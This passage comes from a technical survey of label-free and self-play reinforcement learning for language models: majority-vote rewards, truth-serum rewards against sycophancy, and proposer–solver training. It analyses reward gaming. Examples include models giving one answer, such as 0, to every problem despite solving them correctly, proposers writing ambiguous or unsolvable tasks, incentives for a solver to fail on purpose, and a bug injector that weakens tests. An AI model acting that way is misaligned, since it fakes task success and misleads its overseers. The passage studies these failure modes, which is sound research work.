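However, a more accurate judge can be less consistent. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that asking judges to reason before comparing two answers made them more accurate but also produced more circular preferences.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that the inconsistencies have structure. They asked seven models to compare every pair in sets of 50 items many times, using different wordings and both orders. In one moral dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. Across models and tasks, no single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices, and a mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted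 new choices better.

This is good evidence against simple noise but weaker evidence for circular preferences, because the test also counts milder violations. If a model with a single noisy ranking prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, it should prefer A to C at least 70% of the time. A figure of 65% therefore counts as a violation, even though A still comes first. Several rankings also don't always reflect competing values. OLMo 3 7B behaved as if it had almost five rankings when asked which of two US cities has more people, a question with a correct answer.

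In *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds around any loop of comparisons must add up to zero. In the votes, the sums deviated from zero by more than chance would explain. This can also happen even when preferences don't run in a circle. One explanation Xing offers is that raters have consistent values but notice some differences more easily than others.

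Self-play can help even when preferences don't run in a circle, as one of Xing's examples shows. Raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time, because C's flaws are obvious only next to B. A beats both others, but a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison ranks B first because B beats C by such a large margin. Training on that reward model would favour B, while self-play on the preferences themselves would converge to A.

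If circular preferences come from raters' uneven attention, though, the case for the minimax winner is weaker, because the policy would be spreading its answers to suit what raters overlook rather than what they value.

Average rates may understate how often circles occur in self-play. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found the most inconsistency among models of similar quality, and samples from one policy are usually similar in quality. But moving around a circle of nearly equal answers does little harm. Most of the language-model results above don't show whether a policy is circling, because they measure progress against a fixed opponent, and a policy circling among good answers would keep beating that opponent. A more direct test is to compare the latest policy with saved earlier ones and check whether it loses to any that its predecessors had beaten.

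## Case: rewarding agreement with the majority

When developers have problems but no answer key, they can use majority voting. They sample a group of answers to each problem, treat the most common final answer as correct, and reward every sample that gives it. The more often the model gives an answer, the more reward that answer earns, whereas with cyclic preferences an answer can lose reward because training has made it common. A model's most common answer is right more often than a single sample is, so majority voting can improve the model at first, but the model can also learn to give consistent answers that are wrong.

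### Test-time reinforcement learning

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a model on the questions of a test without using the answers. For each question, it works as follows:

1. The policy writes 64 answers.
2. A program extracts the final result from each, and the most frequent result becomes the label.
3. The method keeps 32 of the answers and gives each a reward of 1 if its result matches the label and 0 otherwise.
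4. GRPO updates the policy on these 32 answers. The next time the question comes up, the updated policy holds a new vote.

The table shows the accuracy of single answers on three mathematics tests and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
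| Qwen3-8B | 26.9% → 46.7% | 57.8% → 69.1% | 82.3% → 89.3% | 48.1% → 53.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

On MATH-500, training on the majority vote did almost as well as training on the true answers to the same questions. Training on one test also raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's scores on the others. But the method needs a model that already has some ability. Mistral-Nemo solved 0.8% of the AIME problems before training and none afterwards.

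Part of the gain probably has little to do with mathematics, because the model seems to have learned to stop and state a result. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens (word fragments), with a limit of 3,072. After training on those problems, it solved 71% of them, and its answers averaged 624 tokens. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) also cites work that traces gains from label-free training to spurious rewards or to test questions in a model's earlier training data.

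### How voting amplifies a lead

Suppose a question has two possible answers and the group has five samples. If the policy is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 68% of the time. If the policy is right 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time. With 64 samples, the majority is right about 95% of the time for the first policy and about 5% for the second.

In the first case, a correct sample in a group of five agrees with the majority, and so is rewarded, 82% of the time. A wrong sample is rewarded 52% of the time, so training makes correct answers more common. In the second case, the percentages are reversed and training makes wrong answers more common. A policy that starts just above 50% accuracy moves towards always being right, and one that starts just below moves towards always being wrong.

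GRPO's baseline doesn't cause this. One sample can change the result only if the other four are split two against two, and then two of those four get the reward whichever side wins. Gao and colleagues therefore list majority voting among the rewards for which GRPO changes only the size of the step.

With more than two possible answers, an answer can be rewarded without having a majority. If 30% of samples are right, 35% share one mistake and the rest are scattered across other answers, training rewards the mistake. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that the probability of the policy's most likely answer converges to 1 under this kind of reward, whether or not that answer is correct.

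If training on one question had no effect on the others, accuracy would stop rising at roughly the level of the untrained model's majority vote. But Zuo and colleagues found that on AMC, single answers from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more than 20 points more accurate than a majority vote among 16 answers from the untrained model. Training on some questions must therefore have improved the model's votes on others.

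The method works on AIME 2024 even though only 37% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's first labels were correct. The paper attributes this to "lucky hits", in which the label is wrong but a wrong answer that differs from it still gets the correct reward of 0. Because the model's mistakes were spread over many different answers, 92% of the rewards matched what an answer key would have given.

This figure is a poor guide to the direction of training. Suppose the true answer is 7 and eight samples give 3, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 and 12. The label is 3, and five of the eight rewards are right, but the update makes 3 more likely and 7 less likely. Whenever the label is wrong, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong answer. The label was wrong for 63% of the AIME problems at the start of training.

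### From early gains to one answer for everything

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by rewarding answers that matched the majority vote of 32 samples per problem. They compared it with a model trained on the true answers, testing both on three other problem sets. When the training problems came from the MATH dataset or older AIME competitions, the model trained on majority votes matched the peak accuracy of the model trained on true answers.

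On DAPO, a challenging collection of 17,398 competition problems, rewarding agreement with the majority also roughly doubled the untrained model's accuracy. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level eventually reached by training with the answer key, and then fell sharply. Each step used 16 problems, so the fall began before the model had been through the collection once. On MATH, a similar collapse came after more than two passes.

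The training reward jumped just as the accuracy collapsed. The model had begun to write almost random text followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem.

The model can earn full reward either by amplifying its most common answer to each problem or by giving the same answer to every problem. The second is easier to learn, particularly for problems on which the model's answers are scattered. Once all the samples agree, every advantage is zero, so the vote can't move the policy away from that answer. Ordinary rewards also narrow a model's output, but an answer key ensures that the rewarded answers are correct.

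*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two answers from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science problems. The model correctly calculates the 68.4 grams of sugar needed for a solution in one, and derives the right formula for the maximum speed of a wheel in the other. Both times it then gives 0 as its final answer and receives the full reward. The model could still solve these problems, but training had taught it to answer 0 instead.

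Some of Zuo and colleagues' runs on AIME 2024 failed differently. These runs used unsuitable settings for sampling randomness or batch size, and the model's output stayed highly random throughout training.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training at the peak, which a developer can find using a small set of problems with known answers. Other remedies change the label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only under strict conditions and also uses the vote to rule out unlikely answers. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a single label discards all the information the other answers contain about the problem.

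These changes should help while the model's answers still vary, but a strict consensus test can't detect a policy that has already collapsed, because its answers all agree. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds evidence from outside the vote by checking answers with tools, so the most common answer can lose if it is wrong. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* noted that the field still lacked a formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

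### Averaging over possible siblings

Even before any collapse, the reward for an answer depends on which other responses happen to be sampled with it. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Marginalized Self-Rewarding RL Drives Zero-Label Self-Evolving*, measured this with Qwen3-8B-Base on a mathematics problem. They kept one correct and one wrong response fixed and drew 100 new sets of 15 other responses for each.

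Under majority voting and three related methods, the reward for the same response varied widely depending on the other samples in its group. Its advantage often changed sign, so training would have made the response more likely in some groups and less likely in others. When an answer key determined the reward, the correct response never had a negative advantage and the wrong one never had a positive advantage.

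In the example with five samples, if the policy is right 60% of the time, a wrong sample has a positive advantage in 50% of groups and a negative one in 48%. A correct sample has a negative advantage in 18% of groups.

The remedy, group-marginalized advantage estimation (GMAE), uses many possible groups instead of one. The policy generates 32 answers and trains on 16 of them. For each of these 16, GMAE draws up to 10,000 different sets of 15 siblings from the other 31 answers and counts how often the answer would match the majority. An answer that matches in 70% of the sets has a 70% chance of a reward of 1. GMAE then averages the GRPO advantage over all combinations of rewards that the 16 answers could receive. Averaging makes the advantages smaller, so GMAE multiplies every advantage in the batch by a common factor, which stayed between 1.15 and 1.35.

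The 70% in this example estimates the answer's own value. GMAE therefore removes noise from the majority-vote reward but doesn't change which answer the vote favours. A mistake shared by most samples still has the highest own value.

Wang and colleagues trained four models on about 14,000 mathematics problems and tested them on eight benchmarks, three of which cover science, general knowledge and programming. All the label-free methods in the table sampled 32 answers per problem.

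| Model | Untrained | TTRL | GMAE with the same vote | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 11.9% | 18.4% | 20.4% | 22.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 17.2% | 27.0% | 28.9% | 34.1% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 27.7% | 34.5% | 37.1% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.8% | 23.5% | 25.2% | 27.4% |

GMAE scored about two points higher than TTRL on every model. Its results also varied less across five runs with different random samples, with the average standard deviation falling from 0.69 to 0.48 points. GMAE reached 38.0% with Qwen3-8B-Base when a slowly updated copy of the model supplied the votes.

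Wang and colleagues suggest that GMAE keeps rare correct answers from disappearing. Late in training, fewer problems had no correct answer among 16 samples with GMAE than with TTRL. But a rare answer seldom matches the majority in any set of siblings, so GMAE should still make it less likely on average, though less erratically than TTRL does.

Another part of the explanation may be that GMAE takes smaller steps when the vote is close. If an answer wins in some sets and loses in others, its positive and negative advantages partly cancel. When Wang and colleagues rescaled each problem separately, which removes this effect, the average for Qwen3-8B-Base dropped from 37.1% to 35.3%. With no rescaling, it was 35.6%.

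Several competing methods improved and then collapsed during training, while GMAE improved steadily. This is encouraging, but the Qwen3-8B-Base run lasted only 211 steps, and a policy that gave the same answer to every problem would still earn the full reward under GMAE. A longer run would show whether GMAE prevents collapse or delays it. The scores in the table also come from each run's best checkpoint, which Wang and colleagues chose using problems with known answers, a choice that a developer without labels couldn't make.

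### Paying for surprisingly common answers

A reward can compare answers within a group without simply favoring agreement. In the Bayesian truth serum, which Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004 for surveys of people, each respondent gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. Answers score higher when they turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, used it as a GRPO reward, with the samples in a group as the respondents. They wanted to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe. If a sample gives answer a, its reward is

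r = log( x(a) / ȳ(a) ) + Σ x(k) log( y(k) / x(k) ),

where x(k) is the share of the group that gave answer k, y(k) is this sample's prediction of that share, and ȳ(k) is the geometric mean of all the group's predictions. The first term, the information score, is positive if the answer is more common than predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero for a perfect prediction and negative otherwise.

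Suppose 70% of a group answers "false" and 30% answers "true". Majority voting would reward "false" regardless of how the samples predicted the group would answer. If every sample predicted an even split, "false" has an information score of 0.34 and "true" has −0.51. If every sample predicted 90% "false", "false" scores −0.25 and "true" scores 1.10, so the minority answer earns more.

The rule favours honesty because holding a view is evidence that others hold it. People who hold a view therefore predict a larger share for it than others do. They think the group's prediction is too low, so they expect their honest answer to be surprisingly common.

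The rewards in a group add up to zero, so subtracting the group average has no effect. If all members give the same answer and predict unanimity, each gets zero reward, whereas majority voting would give each the full reward. Training still can't lead the policy out of that state. The rewards can even favor moving toward unanimity, because an answer that spreads faster than the predictions adjust is surprisingly common (more common than predicted).

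### Results against sycophancy

Mytsyk and colleagues wrote 1,000 true-or-false questions, each with a statement of a user's opinion. They trained SmolLM3-3B on 800 of them in groups of 64. On 100 test questions, adding the user's opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% afterward. Accuracy with the opinion included rose from 80% to 93%.

They also tried parts of the reward and related rules. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

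| Reward | Answers changed by the user's opinion | Accuracy with the opinion present |
|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Correct answers from a key | −18 | +17 |
| Peer truth serum | −15 | +14 |
| Robust Bayesian truth serum | +11 | −13 |

Without the prediction score, nothing kept the predictions accurate, and the policy collapsed onto a single answer. Peer truth serum doesn't use predictions and instead rewards a sample for matching another one, with a larger reward if the model has rarely given that answer before. The robust version also rewards matches, but the reward is no larger for rare answers. Mytsyk and colleagues conjecture that the larger reward for rare answers is what reduces sycophancy. They add that the robust version's rewards are much noisier, which could also explain its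 failure.

The third row is harder to reconcile with the theory. The prediction score doesn't depend on which answer a sample gives, yet it produced most of the improvement on its own. One possible reason is that the prompt states that answers more common than expected will be rewarded. Another is that samples in the majority also tend to predict the group's answers better, in which case the score would partly reward being in the majority, much as TTRL does. Since the model was already right 80% of the time under pressure, such a reward could well have raised its accuracy. Mytsyk and colleagues didn't test majority voting against sycophancy, so their results can't show that rewarding surprisingly common answers works better.

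The effect also varied between models. The share of changed answers fell by 9 points for Phi-3-mini, but only at a checkpoint the researchers picked by hand because the policy later collapsed. For Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B, it rose by 1 to 3 points, which could be due to chance. In conversations where the user pushed back repeatedly, all five models held their position longer after training, and the improvement was statistically significant for three of them. Each result comes from a single run.

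Where labels exist, using them still takes less computation. Supervised training on artificial examples with correct answers reduced the share of changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the computation.

### Respondents that are copies of one model

Prelec's theory assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs about how opinion might be divided, and that each respondent's own opinion is a private signal. Samples from one model fit the first assumption better than people do, because they all come from the same parameters and prompt. Random sampling supplies the private signals.

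The respondents must also be unsure how the group will answer. It is less obvious that copies of one model meet this condition, because the model's parameters and prompt fully determine the probability of each answer. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that the model can't compute this probability while generating a single sample, because that would require averaging over everything it might have written. That seems reasonable for models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. But if a model could predict its own answers perfectly, no answer would be surprisingly common in a large group, so the information score would not reward any answer.

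In the experiments, the model was prompted to predict what percentage of people would answer "true", but the reward compared this prediction with the model's own samples. At least early in training, an answer may therefore have counted as "surprisingly common" if it was more common in the model's samples than the model predicted it would be among people. For questions about popular myths, this comparison could favour the truth for a reason that isn't part of the theory.

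Mytsyk and colleagues prove that in very large groups, an honest answer earns more on average than one that follows the user. They don't prove that training reduces sycophancy, and on a single question, following the user can earn more. If 90% of a model's honest answers agree with the user but the model predicts that only about 50% will, always siding with the user has an information score of 0.59, compared with 0.37 for answering honestly. A group in which every sample reports the opposite of its belief can also earn as much as an honest one. Training avoids this outcome only because the model starts out mostly honest.

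The most important difference from a survey is the source of the signals. People form opinions from partly separate experience, so their combined answers can contain more information than any one person has. Sixty-four samples from one model all draw on the same training. If that training left the model with a false belief, its honest answer will be false, and Mytsyk and colleagues acknowledge that the reward would preserve the error.

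## Case: one model that sets problems and solves them

Majority voting removes the need for an answer key, but someone still has to supply the problems. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 train a language model to write them. The same model acts as the proposer, which writes a task, and the solver, which attempts it several times. The proposer's reward depends on how many attempts succeed, so a wrong answer from the solver can raise that reward. It is therefore important to check whether training could teach a model to fail at its own problems.

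### Alice, Bob and the maze without an exit

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trace the arrangement to 2017 research on simulated agents. In asymmetric self-play, an agent called Alice does something in a simple environment, such as walking to a switch and turning off a light. A second agent, Bob, then has to undo or repeat it. Alice's reward is how much longer Bob takes than Alice, so Alice gets the most reward from tasks it can finish quickly but that take Bob a long time. Alice can't set an impossible task because Alice has to complete it first.

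*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts unsupervised environment design, in which a program designs environments such as mazes for a learner, among the forerunners of its method. If the program earned a reward whenever the learner failed, it would build mazes without an exit. A version from 2020 therefore rewards the program for regret, which is a second agent's score minus the learner's score. If the second agent scores 0.9 and the learner 0.3, the program earns 0.6. In a maze without an exit, both agents score 0, so the program earns 0.

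### Two rewards for difficulty

Absolute Zero trains on short Python programs. The proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the correct output. The solver sees part of this material and has to predict the output, find a suitable input, or reconstruct the program from examples. If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 otherwise.

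A perfect solver would score 1 on any solvable task, so 1 − s is the regret relative to a perfect solver. If every attempt fails, there is no evidence that the task is solvable, and the reward is zero.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, work on mathematics problems without a program to check the answers. They treat the solver's most common answer as correct. If p is the share of attempts that give this answer, the proposer's reward is

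r = 1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for resembling other questions in the batch. With eight attempts and no penalty, the rewards are:

| Attempts counted as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | cannot occur |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Zhao and colleagues' formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right only once, although they describe the reward as highest for tasks of moderate difficulty. The proposer can't reliably get exactly one success, because the solver often fails every attempt at a task that hard, and the reward is then zero. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected reward for eight attempts is (1 − q) − (1 − q)⁸, which is highest when q is 26%. With sixteen attempts, the best success rate falls to 17%.

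R-Zero's reward is highest when half the solver's answers agree, whether or not they are correct. If the solver answers a question eight times and splits evenly between two wrong answers, the question earns the full reward, but if it gives the same wrong answer all eight times, the question earns nothing.

### Can training teach the solver to fail?

In Absolute Zero, the same weights propose problems and solve them. The solver attempts each problem eight times, and changing one correct answer to a wrong one adds 1/8 to the proposer's reward, as long as another attempt succeeds. This is an externality, and its effect depends on which reward the update assigns to the solver's answers.

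Let v be 1 if an answer y to task x is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When each role's text gets credit only for that role's reward, the answer contributes the first line below to the update. When the designer instead pools the rewards, adding λ times the solver's success rate to the proposer's reward and crediting all text with the total, it contributes the second:

v ∇log π(y | x)

(1 − s + λs) ∇log π(y | x) = (1 − (1 − λ)s) ∇log π(y | x).

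The proposer's reward doesn't appear in the first line, so a wrong answer gains nothing from it. In the second line, the total falls as the success rate rises if λ is less than 1, so training favours failure. With λ = ½, one success in eight gives every answer a credit of 0.94, while seven successes give 0.56. With λ = 1, any number of successes from one to eight gives the same credit, so training doesn't push the solver beyond one. Training favours further successes only when λ is above 1.

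The formal objective of Absolute Zero adds the two rewards together, with a coefficient λ, so its true gradient would contain this incentive. The training algorithm doesn't follow that gradient, because it gives each response only the reward for its own role, which in the notation of the earlier cases means α = 0 between the roles. Leaving out the externality keeps the solver from learning to fail here, although it weakened the diversity bonuses.

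R-Zero instead avoids the problem by freezing the solver while the proposer trains. GRPO's usual baseline would also remove the incentive, because it cancels any reward that a whole group shares, but then the solver wouldn't learn to succeed either.

### A separate baseline for each role

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to play both sides of tic-tac-toe, a small poker game and a negotiation game. One player's reward is always the negative of the other's, so pooling the rewards would give zero after every game. The average over both players is also zero, which makes it useless as a baseline.

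Suppose the player who moves first wins 70% of games, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first player's average reward is then 0.4 and the second player's is −0.4. Without a baseline, training on average makes the first player's moves more likely and the second player's less likely, even if both play equally well. *SPIRAL* uses a running average of the reward for each role in each game as the baseline and subtracts it from the player's reward. A win then counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, and a loss counts as −1.4 for the first and −0.6 for the second.

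The prompt specifies the model's role, so a separate baseline for each role reduces noise without changing the expected update. Without these baselines, the model's reasoning before each move shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing within the first 200 steps, and its average score on reasoning benchmarks fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

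Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noise. But in the example above, the baselines lower the average squared reward only from 1 to 0.84. Noise could more easily explain the collapse if the games were more lopsided than in that example.

After training by self-play on all three games, Qwen3-4B-Base improved its average score on eight reasoning benchmarks from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model raised the average only to 39.7%. Self-play added only 1.4 points for a model that had already had extensive reasoning training.

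Absolute Zero also normalizes rewards separately for each of the six combinations of role and task type, subtracting that combination's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Otherwise, a difference in how the rewards for setting and solving problems are scaled would look like a difference in quality.

### Tasks that only look difficult

The rules of a game determine who has won, but a proposer writes its own tasks and can raise its reward by writing bad ones. Unsolvable tasks earn nothing in Absolute Zero, but they would earn the maximum under a reward of 1 − s, where s is the solver's success rate. *Search Self-play* (2025) uses this reward for questions that need a web search. A wrong answer key can also raise the proposer's reward, because the solver's correct answers are marked wrong and the task looks hard.

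Ambiguous tasks are harder to detect. A Python program that prints a set of two words may print them in either order. A solver that traces the program correctly still matches the recorded output only half the time, so the task looks moderately difficult. In R-Zero, a question with two equally plausible readings can split the solver's answers evenly and earn the full reward.

Absolute Zero runs every program twice and rejects it if the outputs differ. But a program whose output depends on which of two equally likely orders occurs will still pass half the time. The check also can't reject a valid task that the solver learns nothing from. For example, a program might scramble a number through hundreds of steps of arithmetic and return the remainder after division by 4. Its output is always the same, but a solver that can't follow the steps will guess correctly about 25% of the time. With eight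 attempts, this success rate gives the proposer almost exactly the highest possible expected reward.

Bailey and colleagues observed a less extreme version of this in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. When the reward depended only on difficulty, the proposer drifted towards long theorems that joined many claims with "or". Late in training, more than 80% of its theorems had this form, compared with less than 10% of the target theorems it was meant to help prove, and its theorems' conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Without a quality check, the solver had more problems to train on but proved fewer of the target theorems.

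### What happens over successive rounds

R-Zero starts with two copies of a model, a proposer and a solver. In each round, the proposer trains for 5 steps and then writes 8,000 questions. The solver answers each question ten times, and R-Zero keeps the questions whose most common answer appears three to seven times. The solver then trains on these questions for 15 steps, with the most common answer as the label. Huang and colleagues compared this with a version in which one model plays both roles. The table shows the share of labels that were correct and the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks, which was 42.6 before training.

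| Round | Two models, score | Two models, correct labels | One model, score | One model, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% | 47.3 | 63.4% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% | 47.0 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% | 45.6 | 32.6% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% | 43.9 | 33.8% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round, and the score fell after the third. The questions did become harder. The first-round solver answered 59% of the first round's questions correctly, but only 47% of the third round's. However, the reward also trains the proposer to write questions on which only half the answers agree, and the system's majority labels are less reliable for these than for questions with near-unanimous answers.

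The exact label accuracy is uncertain because the table uses Gemini's answers as the standard. Accuracy measured against GPT-4o's answers on a different sample shows the same decline, from 79% to 63% over the first three rounds.

Bad labels can't fully explain why training stops working. A model with 0.6 billion parameters got worse after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-written data also reduces variety. Removing the penalty for similar questions lowered the larger model's score from 49.1 to 45.8, which supports this. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) finds that the proposer stagnates early in R-Zero training, at about the time the solver stops improving.

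When one model both set and solved the problems, the score peaked after a single round. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model is overconfident about questions it wrote itself. This is plausible, but label accuracy could also be lower because the shared model wrote harder or more confusing questions. Training a model to write difficult problems changes the weights it uses to solve them, even if it has no direct incentive to fail.

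This interference isn't always harmful. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) trains one model to write and solve optimization problems. Its proposer must produce a correct mathematical formulation and working code, which take the same skills the solver needs, and the paper presents shared weights as an advantage. In Absolute Zero, training both roles gave Qwen2.5-7B an average score of 46.8 on programming and mathematics, compared with 45.4 from training only the solver.

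The second comparison also shows that the difficulty reward may contribute little. The model started at 39.8, so it gained 5.6 of the 7 points even with an untrained proposer. In R-Zero, an untrained proposer provided about two thirds of the gain for Qwen3-8B-Base, but only about a third for the 4-billion-parameter model. Much of the benefit comes from practice on self-written tasks with usable answers, even without training the proposer to adjust the difficulty.

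Absolute Zero did better with a model that already specialised in programming. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's score rose from 40.2 to 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems written by people. Its mathematics average rose by 15.2 points, although all its training tasks were about code.

### Filtering the tasks

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the choice of reward or of tasks matters more for stability. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base both to write Python programs, as the proposer, and to predict their output, as the solver. A filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. The solver earned its reward either for predicting the true output or for agreeing with its other answers for the same program. The proposer's reward was one minus the solver's success rate, measured against either the true output or the output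 the proposer had claimed. Before training, accuracy on test programs was about 14%.

| Solver's reward | Standard for the proposer's reward | Accuracy with filter | Accuracy without filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| True output | True output | 71% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | True output | 67% | 0.2% |
| Agreement | Claimed output | 67% | 0.7% |
| True output | Claimed output | not tested | 0.6% |

Rewarding agreement worked almost as well as rewarding correct answers when the filter was used, but every version collapsed without it. A solver rewarded for agreement soon gave the same wrong answer in every attempt, and this happened faster when the proposer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues think this was because the cleaner tasks made it easier for the solver's answers to converge. When the solver's reward depended on the true output, training collapsed because programs with unpredictable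 outputs filled the training pool.

A second experiment separated the two problems, using a small artificial language in which every program has exactly one output. The untrained model's accuracy was about 53%. Without the filter, solvers rewarded for agreement still fell below that, to 38% and 18%. Solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near it, at 50% and 58%.

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict filter is enough for stability and that no reward is enough without one, but their experiments support a narrower claim. All their proposer rewards gave the maximum for tasks that the solver never solved, so they didn't test Absolute Zero's rule of giving such tasks no reward. And the majority-vote runs described earlier collapsed on human-written competition problems, so rewarding agreement can be unsafe even when the tasks are valid.

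When the filter admitted 5% of the invalid programs, the gap between agreement and correctness in training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy barely changed. Test accuracy was still 65% when the filter admitted 20% of them, then fell to 0.4% at 40%. A developer who watched only the test score would have had little warning, while comparing agreement with true accuracy during training would have revealed the problem early.

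Even with the strict filter, the model learned quickly for only about 160 steps, then more slowly from old tasks until about step 440, when it stagnated. Late in training, fewer than 1% of the proposer's tasks entered the pool. Loosening the filter didn't help, so Pu and colleagues suggest adding outside tasks from time to time.

### Outside material and longer runs

Other systems use outside material from the start. *Search Self-play* starts with known answers and checks that a solver can answer each question from the documents the proposer found. This catches unanswerable questions, which a reward for difficulty would favour. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer between zero and five examples from a small human-labelled set. Showing none leaves room for new kinds of questions. The solver then trains on questions of moderate uncertainty.

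*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses real software projects. One model introduces a bug into a project and hides it by weakening the tests, then has to repair the code so that the original tests pass. Automatic checks confirm that the bug breaks working tests and that every changed file contributes to it. The reward for introducing a bug is −1 if the bug is invalid, −0.8 if it is valid but the solver always or never fixes it, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the fraction of repair attempts that succeed. For valid bugs, this reward is Absolute Zero's multiplied by 1.8 and lowered by 0.8, so both formulas rank them identically.

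The model gained 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, two tests of fixing real software problems. Throughout training, it stayed ahead of a model trained on human-written problem descriptions and tests. Continuing to write new bugs worked better than training only on bugs from earlier self-play. When the prompt simply asked for bugs, the model settled on superficial one-line changes, so Wei and colleagues told it to remove larger pieces of code or undo past changes.

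Bailey and colleagues ran self-play for 200 rounds, compared with R-Zero's four. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 3,323 theorems to prove in Lean. For each unproved theorem, the proposer wrote a related but simpler one. A third copy of the model, the guide, scored the new theorem on its relevance and clarity. The proposer's reward was this score times a difficulty reward. The guide's weights stayed fixed during self-play, so the proposer couldn't change how the guide scored theorems.

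The small model eventually proved more of the theorems than a 671-billion-parameter model did in four attempts each, but it had about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and trained on its successes. A more informative comparison comes from curves fitted to the results, which predict that self-play would eventually solve 7% more theorems than ordinary reinforcement learning on the same set. Without the guide, the predicted final share of theorems solved was 65.5% instead of 67.1%, a small difference given that the estimates varied by about 1.1% when the researchers left out some of the data.

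The target theorems seem to have mattered more than the guide. Without either, self-play did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, even though the proposer produced many suitably difficult problems. Self-play with a frozen proposer did better than this but worse than with a trained one, because the solver soon mastered the kinds of problems the frozen proposer wrote. The guide depended on human judgement, since the researchers wrote its criteria after inspecting flawed problems from a long trial run.

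The solver's answers also had to stay varied. When Bailey and colleagues trained it with CISPO, which compares answers within a group as GRPO does, its answers to each problem became nearly identical. It then solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets zero reward in both cases, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than training on the original theorems alone.

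## Case: when a weak answer raises another's reward

Some of the earlier methods came close to rewarding failure, since pass@k training tolerates wrong answers and pooled rewards in self-play could teach a solver to fail. In this case, training favours a deliberately weak sample because it raises another sample's reward, even though the weak sample itself earns less than a better answer would.

When the policy draws its answers independently, the sibling weight α determines whether training can favour a weak answer for raising its siblings' rewards. It does so if α times the siblings' total gain is larger than the reward lost by replacing a good answer with the weak one. α is zero in REINFORCE and negative in GRPO, so a gain for the siblings never helps the weak answer under either method. The true gradient has α = +1 and can favour the weak answer. A method that lets the model revise an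 answer and credits both attempts with their joint reward can also favour it.

### Throwing a match

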